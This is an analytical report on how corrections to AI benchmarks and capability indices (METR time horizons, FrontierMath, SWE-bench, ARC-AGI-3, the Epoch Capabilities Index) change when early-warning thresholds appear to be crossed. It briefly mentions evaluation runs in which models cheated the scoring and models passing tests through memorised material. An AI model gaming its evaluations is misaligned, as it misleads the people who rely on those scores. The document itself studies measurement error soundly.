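Most of the dates on which METR added a model come from the update log on its time horizon page. That page went live on 6 February 2026, and METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions the new homepage. So METR must have written or assembled the 2025 entries afterwards, and some of them don't fit the other evidence.

The entry for GPT-5 is dated 6 August 2025, one day before OpenAI released the model. METR's stated policy is to publish a horizon once a model is public, so the log is probably off by a day, which hardly affects the lead. The oldest entry, for the addition of DeepSeek-R1, is dated 6 March 2025, almost two weeks before METR published the paper that introduced the metric.

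The log's entries may give the dates of METR's evaluation reports rather than the dates when each horizon first appeared. METR's newsletter archive lists a report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4 April 2025, the same date as in the log, but the March paper had already given that model's horizon. An analyst who relied on the log would get the wrong readable date for a rule of "warn at 55 minutes". For o3, the newsletter and the log both give 16 April.

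The log also omits Claude Opus 4, although TH1 has a value for it, and the launch of TH1.1 on 29 January 2026, which came with new estimates for 14 models. An analyst with only the log would find no entries between 19 December and 3 February and would date the stricter rule's warning at least five days late. The entry for the regularisation fix gives its date but not the old or new values.

Other copies can mix vintages without labeling them. The Wikipedia article still gave Claude Opus 4.6 as 14 hours 30 minutes in its text after an editor had put the corrected 11 hours 59 minutes in the table. The same column of that table had the uncorrected value for GPT-5, 3 hours 34 minutes. The questions and answers on METR's own page also still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, months after TH1.1 had raised it above three hours.

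METR's public code repository contains the data for both TH1 and TH1.1. Its change history is the best place to look for the exact values on a particular day and a first-hand copy of the 119.7 figure that the April crossing depends on.

### Testing takes weeks, and the suite has a ceiling

METR's results have sometimes appeared on a model's release day and sometimes much later. The table compares release dates with the log.

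| Model | Released | In METR's log | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 |

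In theory, running the tests takes about a day. But METR first has to set up access to the model and try different software for giving it tools, using a small separate set of tasks. It then makes about 1,000 runs and has to restart some of them because the software or a task breaks. Afterwards, automatic checks and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring, and METR checks that the limit on how much text the model could use was high enough.

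The delay between testing and publication can erase an indicator's lead, as it may have for Claude Mythos Preview. METR tested the model in March 2026 and listed it on 8 May with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Under a rule of "warn at 16 hours", the public would have received the warning between 8 and 37 days after AISI's report. METR itself would have had the warning before the report if it had the result by the end of March.

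The reference date is questionable here as well. Alexander Barry points out in a forum comment that METR's horizon and AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from an early checkpoint, a version saved before training finished. That checkpoint seems to have been notably less capable than the model Anthropic launched on 7 April. Plotting METR's value at the launch date therefore matches the value with a stronger model than METR tested.

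Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or longer, METR has measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

Near the ceiling, a model's estimated horizon can also fall when its results improve, and it can change a lot with the choice of tasks. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and because the suite had very few longer tasks to pull the curve down, it stayed above 50% out to longer task lengths. Using only METR's private tasks lowered the same model's horizon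 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a handful of public research tasks at which it did very well. A rule to warn at eight hours would therefore give a warning on the full suite but not on the private tasks.

The two-hour rule is far enough below the ceiling to avoid these problems, but a 24-hour rule isn't. A result of "at least 16 hours" doesn't show whether the model has reached 24 hours. The analyst should record it as undecided, because "no warning" would suggest that METR had measured a value below 24 hours. If a suite with longer tasks later puts Mythos Preview at 30 hours, the new chart will show a 24-hour crossing in April 2026 that no public reader could have seen at the time.

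## Benchmark scores that were corrected later

METR revised its time horizons mostly because it had improved its method, but benchmark scores often change because the test contained mistakes. A publisher may discover that the answer key was wrong or that models saw the questions in training, which means that scores people relied on for months were too low or too high. The effect on an indicator's lead time depends on the direction of the error.

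| Flaw in the original test | Original score | Warning that readers got |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys, faulty questions, tests that reject correct work | Too low | Late or missing |
| Tests that accept incomplete work | Too high | Early, possibly false |
| Training on the test items or close copies of them | Too high | Early, possibly false |
| A task set, scoring rule or test software that the publisher later changes | Either | Either |

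METR's new task suite belongs in the bottom row, since it raised o3's horizon and lowered Claude Opus 4.1's.

### How far a flaw moves the warning

Suppose a share *e* of a test's items is broken, so that no answer to them can ever count as correct. Let *a* be the model's true solve rate, the share it would get right if every item worked. If the broken items are neither easier nor harder than the rest, the observed score *s* is

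$$s = a(1-e)$$

A rule that warns when *s* reaches a threshold *T* therefore gives no warning until

$$a = \frac{T}{1-e}$$

If the true solve rate rises by *r* a year, the warning is late by

$$\text{delay} = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{T}{1-e}-T\right)$$

If a fifth of a test's items are broken, even a perfect model would score only 80 percent, and the true solve rate has to reach 62.5 percent before the score reaches 50. If the true rate rises 30 points a year, the score crosses a 50 percent threshold five months late. The delay grows with the threshold, from three months at 30 percent to seven months at 70. A rule to warn at 85 percent would never give a warning.

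Broken items are hard to notice while models are weak. On the same test, a model with a true solve rate of 5 percent scores 4, which is only one point too low. At a true solve rate of 90 percent, the score is 18 points too low.

Training on the test has the opposite effect. If a model has memorised the answers to a share *k* of the items and solves the others at its true rate, then

$$s = k + a(1-k) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{T-k}{1-k} \text{ at the threshold}$$

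If the model has memorised a fifth of the items, the score reaches 50 percent when the true solve rate is only 37.5 percent, so the warning comes five months early. If a different fifth of the items is also broken, the two errors cancel at 50 percent, and the warning comes on the right day by coincidence.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of several hundred original mathematics problems. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets a point only if the answer matches the key. One public problem contained an error, so several models got no point for correctly answering the question as printed.

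Epoch AI released v2 on 12 June 2026. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the numbers of corrected and removed problems, and the other columns follow from those numbers.

| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in v2 | Share of v1 with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

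Models scored higher on v2, but their ranking stayed much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts. We would expect this if most of the errors had caused Epoch's grader to reject correct answers.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives two systems' Tier 4 scores on both versions. The figures are second-hand and have wide margins of error, but they allow a rough test of the formula. Epoch leaves the two public Tier 4 problems out of its scores, so v1 scores are out of 48. If all 19 faulty problems were among those 48, *e* was 0.396.

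| System | v1 score | True solve rate by the formula | v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort setting | 35.4% (April 2026) | 59% | 72.5% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (May 2026) | 79% | 75.6% |

The formula works well for Google's system but explains only part of GPT-5.5's rise. GPT-5.5's v1 score of 35.4 percent means it solved 17 of 48 problems. If it had solved the same 17 and all 12 corrected problems in v2, it would have solved 29 of the 41 private problems, or 71 percent. So it probably also did better on problems that Epoch had not changed, either by chance or because the settings differed. Attributing the whole rise to the corrections, as Digital Applied nearly does, goes too far.

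The correction changes the date on which a rule such as "warn when any system scores 50 percent on Tier 4" is first met. Neither v1 score in the comparison reaches 50 percent. GPT-5.5 scores well above 50 percent on v2, so the crossing dates to April 2026 at the latest in today's data, but the public could not have seen it before 12 June.

The exact date when the warning could be read from the data depends on which models Epoch rescored first. According to backlist, Epoch began with a selection including recent Claude Opus models and promised scores for Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models shortly afterwards. By 14 June, Digital Applied had scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, as well as a score of 56.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The warning therefore became public between 12 and 14 June, and today's data date it 43 to 74 days too early.

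Epoch rescored only some models, so the crossing could move even earlier. By the formula, a v1 score of about 30 percent corresponds to 50 percent on v2. An older model that scored about 30 percent on v1 and has no v2 result yet might replace GPT-5.5 as the first to reach 50 percent if Epoch tested it on v2.

Rescored and new models look alike on a chart, but readers can tell them apart using Epoch's data file. LLM Reference, a site that compiles model scores, quotes rows from the file with each run's start date, such as 4 August 2026 for Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 46.3 percent. If a run started long after the model came out, the score is a backcast or a rescoring, though the start date isn't the date the score was published.

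Version 1 also changed while it was in use. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that on 13 November 2025 Epoch raised the token limit tenfold, because more and more models were running out, and reran some recent strong models. On 23 January 2026 Epoch reported faults in two Tier 4 problems. The first was a grader error, so Epoch regraded the old answers and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had been right. The second was an error in the question itself, so Epoch had to correct it and rerun the models.

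Epoch reran only the models that had scored over 10 percent on Tier 4. A model with four correct answers out of 48, or 8.3 percent, wasn't retested on the corrected problem, though one more correct answer would have raised its score to 10.4 percent. Whether a rule to warn at 10 percent is triggered could thus depend on which models Epoch chose to retest.

Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) is a good starting point for rebuilding the last v1 vintage for Tiers 1–3. Its archived metadata give a publication date of 17 April 2026 and a retrieval date of 11 June, one day before v2. The April date can't be right for the whole series, because the newest value has a reference date of 19 May, so the data must come from between 19 May and 11 June.

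### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, gives a model a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects and runs hidden tests on its fix. The tests come from the fix that human programmers wrote, and some rejected correct fixes that differed from it. OpenAI therefore published a cleaned-up subset in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). Each of 1,699 problems was checked by three experts, and 500 were kept for the subset.

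Eighteen months later OpenAI gave up on the subset too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, which is 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests insist on details that the description doesn't mention. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails.
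- In 26, the tests check for additional features. One description covers a single bug, while the tests come from a fix for three.
- The other 7 have miscellaneous faults.

These counts give an estimate of the highest score a correct solver could get. If the 82 flawed problems are impossible to pass from the description alone and the other 418 are sound, the ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. OpenAI calls the flawed problems "extremely difficult or impossible", so a few may be passable and the true ceiling slightly higher. It also gives the flawed share as "at least" 59.4 percent, so there may be more than 82 flawed problems, which would lower the ceiling.

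A ceiling like this can make progress look slower than it is. In the six months before the audit, the best published score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. The gap between the best score and 100 percent shrank by about a quarter, from 25.1 to 19.1 points, while the gap to the 83.6 percent ceiling shrank by more than two thirds, from 8.7 to 2.7 points. The faulty tests alone could have triggered an analyst's rule for detecting a slowdown.

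This calculation assumes that models passed only sound tasks, which the same audit contradicts. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's later history. If models pass a share *m* of the broken items in this way, the formula becomes

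$$s = a(1-e) + me$$

Suppose a model scores 80 percent by solving 400 of 500 tasks, and 31 of those 400 are among the 82 broken ones. It then solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88 percent. The simpler formula would give 96 percent. Even 88 percent may be too high, because memorization could have helped the model solve sound tasks too.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given its identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but the experiment doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

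OpenAI chose the 138 problems from tasks that a model often failed. Overly strict tests show up among such tasks, but a task whose tests accept incorrect code looks solved, so it would probably never have entered the sample. The audit is therefore much better at finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

### The replacement benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks by other developers, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with a human reviewer judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

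The best models had already reached 80.3 percent, up from 23.3 percent eight months before. That is above the 70 percent ceiling that the simple formula gives when 30 percent of the tasks are broken, so some of the broken tasks must have been passable. Even if the models solved every sound task, they must also have passed at least 28 percent of the broken ones by the agents' count, or 42 percent by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 percent.

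An analyst can't correct a score by dividing it by the share of sound items. For SWE-bench Pro, that would give a corrected solve rate of 115 percent. The correction has to distinguish items that reject good answers from items that accept bad ones, and publishers rarely give enough detail to do this.

Publishers can check for training exposure by keeping some items secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in v1, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs. Five were among the 20 that OpenAI doesn't have, so the model solved a quarter of those and about a tenth of the others. Eight problems are too few to prove much, but training on the test would have produced the opposite result.

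### Test software

Scores also depend on the program that connects a model to the test. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified, including the tools and token limits, and retested key models. Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that scores improved significantly and that its default chart now leaves out results from before the upgrade. Today's default chart therefore doesn't show the scores that the public saw in January.

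Technical failures can distort scores, as wrong answer keys do. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally had to count those problems as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2 percent. It might have scored a few points higher without the errors, but they probably made little difference because the model was weak at these problems.

Two organisations can also publish different scores for the same model at the same time. Anthropic claimed 65 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, while Epoch AI measured 55 percent over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings. A rule of "warn at 60 percent" would give a warning only with Anthropic's score. Neither score is a correction of the other, so the rule has to specify which evaluator's scores to use.

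### ARC-AGI-3

Sometimes the test works as planned and the publisher changes its mind about how to count. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, doesn't just count the levels a model completes. In the original rule, set out in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is

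$$S = \min\left(1,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is now the number of actions the model took and *h* the number taken by the second-best of the human testers. A model that needs 100 actions where that person needed 10 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games.

At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest at 0.37 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.26 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25 percent. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best person to the median one and let a model earn credit for beating that baseline by up to 15 percent (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). After the rescoring, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest launch score, at 0.50 percent.

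ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one person's unusually lucky run could previously set the standard for a level. Under the old cap, a single weak level also lowered the total of a player who did very well on all the others.

Such a change can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example. Model A completes a level in 40 actions, where the second-best human took 10 and the median human took 12. Model B completes another level in 50 actions, where the second-best human also took 10 but the median human took 20. For the same play, A scores 6.25 percent and B scores 4 percent under the old rule, while A scores 9 percent and B scores 16 percent under the new one.

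Gemini's lead over Claude at launch in March was tiny, equivalent to completing one introductory level. Official scores come from 55 private games. In a game with five levels, the first level is worth a fifteenth of that game's score, so completing it as efficiently as the human standard adds about 0.12 points to the overall score.

The rescoring still matters to a rule of "warn when any model reaches 0.5 percent". In today's data, that crossing falls on 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was released. The benchmark didn't exist until March, and the new scoring rule didn't exist until 14 April, so the public couldn't have had the warning until at least 68 days after the release. Most of that delay is due to the benchmark being created after the release, and at least two weeks of it is due to the later change in scoring.

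A document's date doesn't always show which scoring rule it uses. A copy of *ARC-AGI-3* with 20 April 2026 on its title page still has the old rule and scores, six days after the new ones were announced in the changelog.

By September the choice of test software mattered much more than the scoring rule had. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Anyone setting a rule to warn at 90 percent has to specify which result counts.

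ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. The March rule used the second-best human as the baseline, so the same play would have looked less impressive under that rule.

### Which score to use

The scores published at the time, mistakes included, show when a reader could have had a warning, but judging whether the warning was right requires the corrected scores. For example, a reader who saw GPT-5.5's score of 35.4 percent in April 2026 would have been right that no published score had reached 50 percent, but wrong to conclude that the model could solve only about a third of such problems.

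Reporting both scores also separates two reasons for a short lead. An indicator may have crossed its threshold late because the models improved late, or because faulty items hid the improvement. In the second case, a better test might have given more notice.

A corrected score can also turn out to be wrong. SWE-bench Verified was itself a correction, and eighteen months after its release OpenAI's audit found serious faults in it. The analyst should record which version supplied the "true" score and expect that score to change.

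### Could readers have known about the flaws?

Readers sometimes learn that a score is wrong before anyone publishes the corrected one. On 11 May 2026, a month before v2, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. From then on, a careful reader could adjust the published scores.

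The table shows what different beliefs about the share of broken items would have implied for the two Tier 4 scores.

| Assumed share of broken items | GPT-5.5, published 35.4% | AI co-mathematician, published 48% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 48% |
| 5% | 37% | 50% |
| One sixth (half the flags valid) | 42% | 58% |
| One third (all flags valid) | 53% | 72% |

For GPT-5.5, the estimated solve rate reaches 50 percent only if nearly nine tenths of the flags are valid, but for Google's system it exceeds 50 percent even if only half of them are. A reader whose rule was to warn when the estimated solve rate, rather than the published score, reached 50 percent would therefore have had a warning in May, 12 to 32 days before v2, depending on the day Google's score came out.

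Probably no one outside Epoch could have known earlier. Digital Applied says early human reviews found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, but it doesn't identify the document where this estimate appeared. Without the original document and its date, the figure shouldn't go into a vintage. It wouldn't have helped much anyway. If 5 percent of the problems are broken, GPT-5.5's score barely changes, and the result for Google's system is so close to 50 that which side it falls on depends on rounding.

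Epoch had itself published an estimate that 5 to 10 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks had errors. That would put the highest achievable score between 90 and 95 percent, well above the 83.6 percent implied by OpenAI's audit. Readers who knew Epoch's estimate had a reason for caution, but they would still have blamed the models for too many failures caused by faulty tasks.

The two benchmarks differ in who could have found the mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is public, so from August 2024 anyone could have read the tests and noticed that one of them required a function name that isn't in the description. FrontierMath's problems are mostly secret, so outsiders couldn't check most of them. Epoch could have checked them sooner, and so could OpenAI for the problems it had.

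Finding the errors took a lot of expert time, however. OpenAI needed at least six engineers to check each of its 138 problems, and checking a Tier 4 answer can take a mathematician days. OpenAI notes that current models make such flaws easier to find than they were even a short time ago, and Epoch also used AI in its review. Some of the delay may therefore have been unavoidable, because the best tools for finding the errors were the models that the tests were meant to measure.

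## Composite indices and the dating of a change in trend

A single benchmark usually saturates before it can show whether AI progress has sped up. A composite index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, uses 41 benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* dates the launch of the ECI to October 2025, but its chart goes back to 2023, so the values for models released before the launch are backcasts. In the September 2026 data, the first model above 145 is OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025. Nobody could have applied a "warn at 145" rule until the index launched six months later.

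### How Epoch fits the index

The ECI borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model *m* should get on a benchmark *b*:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI value), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. As in METR's logistic curve, a model should score 50 percent when *C* equals *D*, and *α* sets how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

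Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to be included.

The formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch fixes both by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150:

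$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20\times\frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

These two models have no confidence interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

### Why old scores move

Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that "values may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". Two invented examples show how.

Suppose an old model scored 50 percent on benchmarks A and B, and the fit gives both a difficulty of 140. The model's capability is then 140. Epoch then adds several new models that do well on A and badly on B, so the fit raises B's difficulty to 142. The old model's 50 percent on B now indicates a higher capability, and its overall capability estimate rises to about 141.

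The second example concerns the anchors. Before Epoch rescales the results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 0, GPT-5 at 2.0 and model Y at 2.4, which gives Y an ECI of 154. A good result on a new benchmark then raises GPT-5 to 2.1. Because GPT-5 is fixed at 150 on the published scale, Y falls to 152.9, although it was not tested on the new benchmark.

Epoch has also changed what the anchor refers to. In the replies to the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch's staff said that GPT-5 at medium effort was set to 150. By December 2025, the table listed GPT-5 at high effort at 150 instead. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports a further change, to using each model's best result across all settings. Epoch's page of September 2026 describes uncertainty estimates from resampled data, but its current method is Bayesian, so the fitting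 procedure has probably changed since then too.

### Two editions compared

Epoch AI published a table with data to December 2025 in an analysis of whether progress had accelerated. It published another with data as of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | December 2025 edition | September 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.80 | 126.19 | +0.39 |
| Llama 3-70B | 18 April 2024 | 119.12 | 122.56 | +3.44 |
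| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 August 2025 | 139.77 | 141.11 | +1.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | – | 155.07 | – |

The December edition used a special fit that also included models from before 2023, so not all of these changes come from new test results. Epoch found that this fit barely changed the models' ranking.

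In the December edition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but in the September edition GPT-5.2 was a quarter of a point ahead. The rule "warn when OpenAI takes the record back from Google" gives no warning in the December edition, but in the September edition it gives one dated 11 December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro, released the same day as GPT-5.2, scored higher and took the record in that edition. Without the Pro version, the warning would depend on GPT-5.2's quarter-point lead.

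A gap this small means very little. In September the 90% interval was 151.3 to 155.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and 151.7 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2. Some of that uncertainty comes from the anchors and affects both models alike, so the gap is known somewhat better than the intervals suggest. But the gap had just changed by 2.2 points between editions.

Records now often depend on small margins. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's count of 17 changes of leader since February 2024 and a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, ProPakistani reported its score as 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. The September edition lists it at 162.5. In the September data, a rule of "warn at 162" appears to have been met when the model was released in June, although the score published at the time was below 162.

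### When did progress speed up?

Some signal rules, such as "warn when progress accelerates", concern the slope of a trend rather than its level. Epoch first tried to date an acceleration using the 17 models that had set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for that breakpoint, and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

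The 90% interval for the date of the change in trend spans 17 months, from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. When Epoch applied the same method to METR's time horizons, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

Epoch changed its description of the change in trend in April 2026, when Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve. Two separate lines performed best, one for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. Unlike the earlier fit, this allows a sudden jump as well as a change of slope. Epoch's September page uses the same split and starts the faster trend on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The record for reasoning models has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other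 models.

On 12 September 2024, the September trend line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the line for other models is at 132.6, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. A trend made of two lines that have to meet can't reproduce a jump, so it starts climbing before the jump happens. This probably explains part of the difference between the April and September dates. The interval around the April date doesn't include the September date because it allows for noise in the data but not for the wrong shape of curve.

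The table compares the estimated start of each acceleration with the date on which the public could read about it.

| Finding | Start of the faster trend | Published | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's note on a possible speed-up in its horizons | Start of 2024 | March 2025 | 15 |
| Two-slope fit of the ECI | 8 April 2024 | 17 December 2025 to 16 April 2026 | 20–24 |
| Same method on METR's horizons | October 2024 | 17 December 2025 to 16 April 2026 | 14–18 |
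| ECI, reasoning models separate | 12 September 2024 | 16 April 2026 | 19 |
| ECI, updated data | 12 September 2024 | 1 September 2026 or later | At least 24 |
| METR's study of Anthropic | October 2025 | 5 November 2026 | 12–13 |

The page with the two-slope fit is undated, but it must have been published between 17 December 2025, when the newest model it includes came out, and the April report, which refers to the analysis as earlier work. Given this uncertainty and the 90% interval for the start date, the delay could be from 16 to 37 months.

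### Why a bend takes so long to see

As with the output gap, only later data can show whether a new point above the trend line is the start of faster growth or just an unusually good model.

The wait can be estimated. Suppose records come out evenly, *m* of them over *T* years, and typically miss the trend line by *s* points. The standard error of the new slope is then roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{s\sqrt{12}}{T\sqrt{m}}$$

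Since mid-2024, ECI records have typically deviated from the trend line by about 1.7 points and have come about every eight weeks. At that rate, the standard error of the new slope is 6.5 points a year after six months, 3.6 after nine months and 2.3 after a year. The slope rose by about 7 points a year, so the change would take about nine months to exceed two standard errors. The real wait is longer, because the old slope is also uncertain and nobody knows the date of the break in advance.

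*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, simulated the same problem, varying the number of new models from 40 to 120 a year and the number of new benchmarks from 2 to 10. It tested accelerations of 2.5 and 5, apparently multiples of the old pace, so both exceed the factor of 1.85 that Epoch later found.

A jump is especially hard to tell from a change of slope when only a few models come after it. thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace. thezvi thinks the unreleased models that METR saw made that reading untenable.

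### A replay

Epoch's December table contains enough data to ask when the two-slope fit would first have beaten a single line. The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises each additional number that has to be estimated:

$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + 2k$$

Here *n* is the number of records, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and *k* is 2 for one line and 4 for two slopes with a breakpoint. A lower value is better. On all 17 records, this calculation gives 48.8 for one line and 43.6 for two slopes, which match Epoch's figures.

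The next table cuts off the data after successive records.

| Newest record | Date | Best two-slope fit, points a year | AIC advantage over one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 45, then 3 | 8.3 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 45, then 6 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 40, then 7 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 April 2025 | 8, then 17 | −0.5 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 8, then 17 | 1.4 |
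| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8, then 16 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 8, then 15 | 5.2 |

A two-slope fit showing a speed-up first beats a single line in April 2025, a year after the estimated break. Two slopes also fit better for most of 2024, but they show a slowdown. A rule that warns whenever two slopes fit better than one would therefore have signaled a slowdown in May 2024, when Epoch now thinks the trend was speeding up. A rule for detecting acceleration also has to require that the second slope be steeper than the first.

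The apparent slowdown depends on four models from late 2021 and early 2022 whose scores are very uncertain. If the data start with GPT-4 in March 2023 instead, a fit with a speed-up already has the better AIC on 24 May 2024. But that fit estimates four numbers from five records, so it is hardly evidence. A stricter version of AIC for small samples gives April 2025 for the data from GPT-4 onwards and August 2025 for all 17 records. I would take April to August 2025 as the answer.

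One record close to the break seems to have the wrong date. The December edition has a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September edition lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the high score probably belongs to the later version. Without that record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes the record holder in June 2024 and the estimated break moves from 8 April to 13 May, but April 2025 is still the first month in which the two-slope fit is better.

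This is a pseudo-real-time replay because it uses values calculated in December 2025. No reader could have run it in April 2025, since the index didn't exist until six months later. Most of the delay would have remained even if the index had been running all along, because the first year of the delay was spent waiting for enough models.

### METR's doubling time

In March 2025, METR estimated that its time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this.

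The speed-up looked much clearer in January 2026, when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the new task suite.

| Published | Data | Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TH1 | 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | TH1 | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | TH1.1, with TH1 values for the oldest models | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
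| January 2026 | TH1 | 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

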